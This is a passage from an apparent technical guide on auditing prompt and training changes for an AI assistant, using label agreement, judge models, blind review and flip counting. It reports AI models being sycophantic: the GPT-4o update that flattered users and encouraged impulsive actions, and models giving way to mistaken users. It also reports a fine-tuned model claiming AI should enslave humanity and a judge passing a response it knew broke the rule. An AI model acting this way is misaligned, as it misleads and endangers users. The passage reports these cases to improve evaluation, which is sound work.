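Knowing the judge's opinion can also influence the person who rechecks a label. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about how to analyse data. Grading a transcript is a different task, but an auditor who reads a fluent explanation of why the label is wrong may well defer in the same way.

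A better recheck is blind and includes cells on which the judge and the labeller agreed:

1. Take all 20 disputed cells and a random 40 of the 80 agreed ones.
2. Mix them and remove the labels, the judge's verdicts and its explanations.
3. Have someone who did not write the original labels grade all 60 by the written criterion.
4. Count each result from an agreed cell twice, since these 40 cells represent 80.

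If the new grader finds four errors among the 40 agreed cells, the estimate for all 80 is eight errors, and the judge's estimated accuracy is 84% with a standard error of about three points. The auditors should do this regrading before they start tuning. Once they know which labels the new prompt fails to match, they have a reason to doubt those labels in particular, and correcting them would favour the prompt.

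This check is reliable only if the new grader understands the criterion. A colleague who learned the task from the original labeller may repeat any misunderstanding that labeller had, so it helps if the person responsible for the criterion grades some of the cells.

### Agreement among judges

Collecting human labels is slow, so auditors may hope to improve a rubric by making several judge models agree with one another. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this idea in October 2026 with five judge models from three companies and three sets of existing texts with human ratings: news summaries, medical conversations and general chats.

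The procedure split each rubric into clauses and had the judges apply every clause to a development set. A language model then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. For comparison, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. Nobody used human ratings to select or edit a clause. The final results came from articles and conversations outside the development set.

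Han and Kim measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the summaries and chats, they measured agreement with people by how similarly the judges and the human raters ranked the texts. For the medical conversations, they compared the judges' majority verdict with that of physicians. Each human measure is at most 1, and the table shows the changes from the original rubric, with 95% intervals:

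| Texts | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| General chats | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the first result, greater agreement among judges of news summaries, met the criteria that Han and Kim had set in advance. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses produced almost none of this gain, so choosing the disputed clauses made a difference. The fall in agreement with physicians was not statistically significant after correction for the nine planned tests.

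For the summaries, the new rubric made the judges more consistent on texts that weren't used in editing it, so the gain wasn't adaptive overfitting. But it didn't bring them detectably closer to the experts. Han and Kim suggest that when an unclear clause has several reasonable readings, a model that rewrites it without human labels has no way to determine which one the raters had in mind, so the judges may agree on the wrong one.

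Han and Kim did not test whether the rubrics were equivalent, so the trial can't rule out a small gain or loss in agreement with people. In the medical conversations, the edits covered only five of 34 criteria, and those five applied to about 15% of the cases. Three of the five judges came from the same company as the model that edited the rubrics, so the new wording may have suited them especially well. The results are a good reason not to use agreement among judges as the only goal, but they are weaker evidence about how clearer rubrics affect accuracy in general.

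Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear rubric clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. But this method misses cases where both judges make the same mistake. One medical criterion passed a response only if it did not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude correctly noted in its explanation that the response broke the rule, but passed it anyway. Han and Kim caught the mistake because they had written the test responses themselves and knew which were bad. Auditors can do the same by adding a few obviously good and bad responses for every clause of a rubric, including any clause that passes a response for *not* doing something.

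## When should a change be judged on its full effect?

Label agreement covers only labelled cells. A new prompt can alter the assistant's replies in every conversation, so auditors also need to know what it does in unlabelled cells, to other behaviours and to ordinary tasks. Together these make up the change's *full effect*. Measuring it takes more work than counting matches with labels and isn't always necessary.

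### When label agreement is enough

Suppose a phone company uses a language model to forward each incoming message to its billing team or its technical team. Staff have labelled a random sample of last month's messages with the team that should handle each one. The developers can judge a new prompt by its agreement with these labels on held-out messages, for three reasons:

- The label nearly defines the criterion, because the right team is whichever one the staff would choose.
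- The labelled messages represent the intended use.
- The change can't act anywhere else, because the model outputs one of two words and nothing else uses its prompt.

The phone contract audit meets none of these requirements. A reply can match the label "hold" and still be rude or badly explained, 80 of the 100 labels come from two of the four conditions, and the prompt affects every conversation the assistant has.

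### Changes that act outside the labelled cells

A general instruction applies even to kinds of conversation that nobody thought to test. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to make a new model write less. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless a task needed more. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

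When a change is tested on many evaluations, the worst result will often be a small drop due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation if two models show a similar drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to this prompt.

Training can even change behaviour it didn't target. Kaplan cites a study in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led it to claim, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. An overall score can miss such side effects. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average score for seven aspects of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

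The measured effect of a change can also depend on the test settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore get behaviour that an audit run with reasoning on would miss.

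### Labels for one side of a trade-off

If every label concerns a mistaken user, an assistant can get a perfect score by ignoring all users. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both sides. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after each answer the user objected without giving a reason. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that were right, $k$ the share of right answers that the model then abandoned, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrected. The objection changes accuracy by

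$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

One model, Qwen3-4B, first answered 66% of questions correctly. After the objection, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). An audit with labels only for right first answers would have recorded the abandoned answers but missed the larger number of corrections. When Lee cut off replies at 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared, so auditors should allow replies as long as those in real use.

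Lee also altered the model's internal activations to make it stick to its answers. In a version without written reasoning, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero. The share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy stayed the same.

Instructions can have similar side effects. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested prompts meant to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. Either the user or a source described as reliable endorsed an answer that differed from the model's own, and the endorsed answer was correct on half of the questions. The prompts mentioned only users, but they also made models less likely to follow these sources. Across four frontier models, the drop in following users and the drop in following sources had a correlation of 0.87.

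One of the prompts asked the model to avoid being too agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim is correct. Shapira and colleagues also tried it on two small models:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to a mistaken user | 57.4% | 21.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.0% | 35.9% | 67.9% | 57.7% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 46.4% | 47.5% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
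| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 62.4% | 37.2% | 39.6% | 22.4% |

The Llama result looks very good in the first row, but the model's score on MMLU fell by 21 points, which an auditor who read only that row would miss. Its score on the harder version, MMLU-Pro, did not fall, so the prompt may have disturbed how the model gives answers more than what it knows. An auditor who tested only MMLU-Pro would also have missed the drop. On Qwen, the same prompt barely reduced sycophancy and still lowered the MMLU score by ten points.

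Training against sycophancy carries a similar risk. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave way 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers 49 to 54 points less often after seeing real evidence. The same kind of training improved both behaviours on questions about lesser-known people and things, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But when Ma and colleagues trained four models for both goals at once, each model failed to improve both behaviours on at least one of four datasets.

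*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a comparable problem in models fine-tuned against sycophancy, which accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of corrections when a user tentatively offered the right answer.

Labels with only two values can also miss a third kind of reply. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction against sycophancy often reduced wrong answers that echoed the user. But with reasoning switched off, the instruction also turned about a fifth of the correct answers from two of the three models into expressions of uncertainty. An auditor who sorts replies into "hold" and "change" has to decide which label to give these uncertain replies.

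### Weak labels and cells the author has seen

Some labels are weak evidence even when they cover the right conditions. If an audit has only 20 labels, each one accounts for five percentage points of agreement. Disputed labels may reflect only one person's view, and labels made before the current criterion may reward behaviour that the auditors no longer want.

Agreement is also poor evidence when whoever made the change could see the labelled cells. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a language model rewrite a prompt for recognising hearsay, a kind of statement that courts often exclude. Accuracy on 64 test examples rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the model had no access to those examples, and to 95.3% when it received them as feedback. This was a single small experiment, but the difference was large.

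### A gain of 8 that hides a loss of 12

The auditors of the phone contract assistant add the instruction "keep your answer unless it is shown to be wrong". Among the 100 labelled cells, this corrects ten wrong ones and makes two correct ones wrong, so agreement rises from 80 to 88.

The development set has another 400 cells without labels. When the auditors run both prompts on these, the assistant holds its answer under one prompt and changes it under the other in 60 cells. Reviewers who don't know which prompt produced which reply judge the new outcome better in 20 of these and worse in 40. The net effect over all 500 cells is (10 − 2) + (20 − 40) = −12.

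The flips might be distributed like this, if each kind of argument has ten labelled cells:

| Condition | Labelled cells | Better | Worse | Unlabelled cells | Better | Worse | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare objection or claimed expertise | 80 | 9 | 0 | 170 | 13 | 2 | +20 |
| Weak argument | 10 | 1 | 0 | 115 | 7 | 1 | +7 |
| Sound argument | 10 | 0 | 2 | 115 | 0 | 37 | −39 |
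| Total | 100 | 10 | 2 | 400 | 20 | 40 | −12 |

The instruction helps when the user is mistaken, but it causes a problem when the user says that their employer pays half of contract B. That fact doesn't show that the first answer was wrong, because A was cheaper at the listed prices. The assistant therefore follows the instruction literally and keeps recommending A.

Sound arguments make up a quarter of the development set but only a tenth of the labelled cells. If the auditors had weighted the labelled results by condition, the apparent gain would have shrunk from 8 points to about 3. It would still have looked like a gain, because ten cells are too few to measure the damage well.

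The total of −12 also depends on the mix of conditions. The instruction raises the pass rate by 7.2 points in the three conditions where the assistant should keep its answer, and lowers it by 31.2 points when the objection contains a sound argument. The two effects cancel out when about 19% of objections contain a sound argument. If the true share is 5%, the instruction raises the overall pass rate by about 5 points, and the auditors have to decide whether that gain is worth a 31.2-point drop for users who are right.

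Simple significance tests can overstate the evidence in the totals. On the paired sign test, an instruction with no effect would win at least 10 of 12 flips about 2% of the time, and lose at least 40 of 60 about 0.7% of the time. The test treats every flip as independent, but the five wordings of one objection tend to flip together. If they always did, the 60 flips would amount to 12 independent ones, with eight losses, and chance would produce a result at least that bad 19% of the time.

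The harm to sound arguments is still evident after this correction. Each family contains five such cells, so the 39 losses must come from at least eight families, and no family showed a gain. If better and worse were equally likely, the chance of eight losses out of eight would be 1 in 256. Even after allowing for the four conditions the auditors looked at, the chance is only about 1.6%.

A real instruction may have much less effect than this invented one. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this did not measurably change how often the model abandoned right answers or corrected wrong ones.

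### How much a small net change can hide

In their main experiment, published in October 2026, Mitra and Mahmud counted such flips in real prompt revisions. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, over at most three rounds. The tasks covered law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. For each final prompt, they counted the test examples that became correct ($R$) and those that became incorrect ($G$). The net change is $R-G$, and the *churn* is $R+G$.

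Some of the results were:

| Task | Model | Validation change (points) | Test change (points) | Became correct | Became incorrect | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 49 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 | 49 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 | 42 |
| Protecting private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 | 38 |
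| Exam questions | GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 | 393 |

In the first row, the number of correct examples fell by one, while 17 examples flipped. Churn was at least five times the net change in five of the nine combinations of task and model. But in the privacy row, a large gain came without any losses, so auditors can't infer churn from the score.

Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on the test examples. The optimiser had also received the validation examples as feedback, so in audit terms they were part of a development set. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, and test accuracy fell by one example in three of those.

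Sampling noise caused some of the churn. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following examples, one result flipped, whereas ten flipped after an edit to a different starting prompt. The averages are rough because they ran each main configuration with only one random seed and used small test sets.

Small training steps can also break about as many correct answers as they fix wrong ones. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a model trained briefly on medical questions was tested on four other tasks. It got 3.56% of examples wrong that it had previously got right, and 3.61% right that it had previously got wrong, so average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

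### Reviewing a change step by step

Auditors can estimate the full effect of a new prompt as follows:

1. Write down what the change should improve and what it might damage.
2. Run the old and new prompts several times on every development cell.
3. Have people compare the replies in flipped cells without knowing which prompt produced them.
4. Weight the flips by severity.
5. Check other behaviours and ordinary abilities.
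6. Confirm the result on held-out cells.

In the example, the first step might produce the goal "fewer concessions to bare objections, and no more than a two-point loss on sound arguments". The auditors then know where to look for harm and cannot choose a goal after seeing the flips.

Developers should run all the cells of an evaluation because it is hard to guess which ones a change will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals that might predict which correct answers a model update would turn wrong, and found none that works everywhere.

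Repeated runs separate real flips from noise. If the assistant passes a cell with probability $p$, two runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 18% when it is 0.9. Suppose the auditors instead run each prompt five times, and count a flip only if one prompt passes at least four times and the other at most once. The chance of a false flip then falls to 7% when $p$ is 0.5 and below 0.1% when it is 0.9. Smaller shifts won't meet this rule, so the auditors should use it to choose transcripts to read, and compare average pass rates over all the runs to measure the total effect.

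Kaplan also suggests comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change comes from noise.

Repeated runs can make a comparison far more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models tested on 164 programming problems. Without pairing the models' results on each problem, a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs can't make up for missing scenario families, though, because they only reduce the noise in the model's own answers.

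Reviewing flips takes less work than labelling everything. In the phone contract example, reviewers compare replies in 60 unlabelled cells instead of grading all 400. They should see the two replies in random order. Some pairs should come from cells that did not flip, because the assistant may give the same answer under both prompts but become curt under one. Style can reveal which prompt produced a reply, for instance if the new prompt makes the assistant keep asking for proof. The auditors can check for this by asking reviewers to guess which reply is new. If the guesses are usually right, the review wasn't blind.

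Weighting flips by severity can reverse the result. Suppose four of the 30 improvements and one of the 42 deteriorations concern medicine doses, and the auditors count each of these ten times. The improvements then add up to 66 and the deteriorations to 51, so the net effect changes from −12 to +15. The auditors therefore have to choose the weights before they see the flips. They should also list severe flips separately, so that four repaired dose cells don't hide one dangerous new failure.

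The auditors might also check other behaviours, such as whether the assistant still refuses dangerous requests and answers ordinary questions correctly. If they report "no change", they should also report the largest change the test could have missed. The capability checks on the automated researchers' methods could have missed a change of more than ten points.

After reading the flips, the auditors will probably reword the instruction. The wording "Keep your answer unless the user gives a fact or reason that changes it" would cover the employer's contribution. Because the flips guided this wording, the held-out test must include enough sound arguments to detect the harm that prompted the revision.

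### When testers and metrics disagree

Sometimes the only sign of harm is that people who know a model well find the new version odd. OpenAI had such a warning in April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process specifically measured sycophancy.

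After OpenAI released the update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and later described its decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The metrics covered only one side of a trade-off. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it thinks they may together have made the model more sycophantic. Auditors should therefore test the combined version planned for release, even after testing each change separately.

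OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions or other indirect signs, even when metrics look good. The case shows that testers can notice a fault that the metrics miss, but not how often they are right, because OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless updates also made testers uneasy. Auditors can check a vague doubt by asking the tester for a few conversations that felt wrong, writing similar cells and running both versions on them.

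### Can reviewers excuse any result?

Label agreement has the advantage that anyone can recompute it, using labels that existed before the new prompt. Judging the full effect leaves more to people's judgement. If a team's favourite prompt lowers agreement from 80 to 74, the team could read the unlabelled flips, call most of them improvements, weight those heavily and adopt the prompt anyway.

Fixing the criteria and weights beforehand removes much of the auditors' freedom to adjust them to suit the results. If they have already set a limit of two points for losses on sound arguments, they can't later decide that such arguments don't matter. But no written criterion covers every reply, so someone will still have to decide whether "A is cheaper, though your employer's share may matter" counts as holding to an answer or changing it.

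Blinding helps with these judgements because a reviewer who can't identify the new prompt can't deliberately favour it. If a reviewer misjudges a share $e$ of the flips at random, the expected net effect is $1-2e$ times the true one. With 20% of verdicts wrong, a true net effect of −20 would appear as −12 on average. On average, then, random mistakes make the harm look smaller, but they don't turn it into a benefit unless the reviewer is wrong more often than right. Shared tastes are a greater danger, because reviewers who like firm replies will favour a prompt that produces them even if they don't know which prompt is new.

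A second reviewer from outside the team can reveal how much the result depends on taste. Suppose they agree with the first reviewer on 48 of the 60 unlabelled flips but judge the other 12 to be improvements rather than deteriorations. The net effect over all 500 cells then changes from −12 to +12. The auditors should have whoever is responsible for the criterion decide the 12 disputed cases, again without knowing which prompt produced which reply, instead of averaging the two results.

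Under a stricter rule, auditors can use a review to block a change but never to approve one that scored badly. The new prompt would have to keep agreeing with the labels and also pass the review. OpenAI's commitment is consistent with this rule, since it allows testers' doubts to stop a launch despite good metrics. The rule removes the temptation to explain away a bad score, but it also means faulty labels can block good changes, unless blind regrading has already corrected the labels.

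The auditors can also end up tuning the instruction to the reviewers' verdicts. After the first review, they have 60 new labels, and they could keep rewriting the instruction until the reviewers approve of every flip. These labels are an especially narrow sample because they come only from cells that the first wording changed.

Mitra and Mahmud tested a similar kind of feedback in a small experiment with the hearsay task. Telling the optimiser which examples its last edit had fixed or broken reduced flips from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, out of 25 development examples. Test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without this information. A prompt that satisfies the reviewers on familiar cells therefore still needs to be tested on held-out families, preferably with reviewers who took no part in the earlier rounds.
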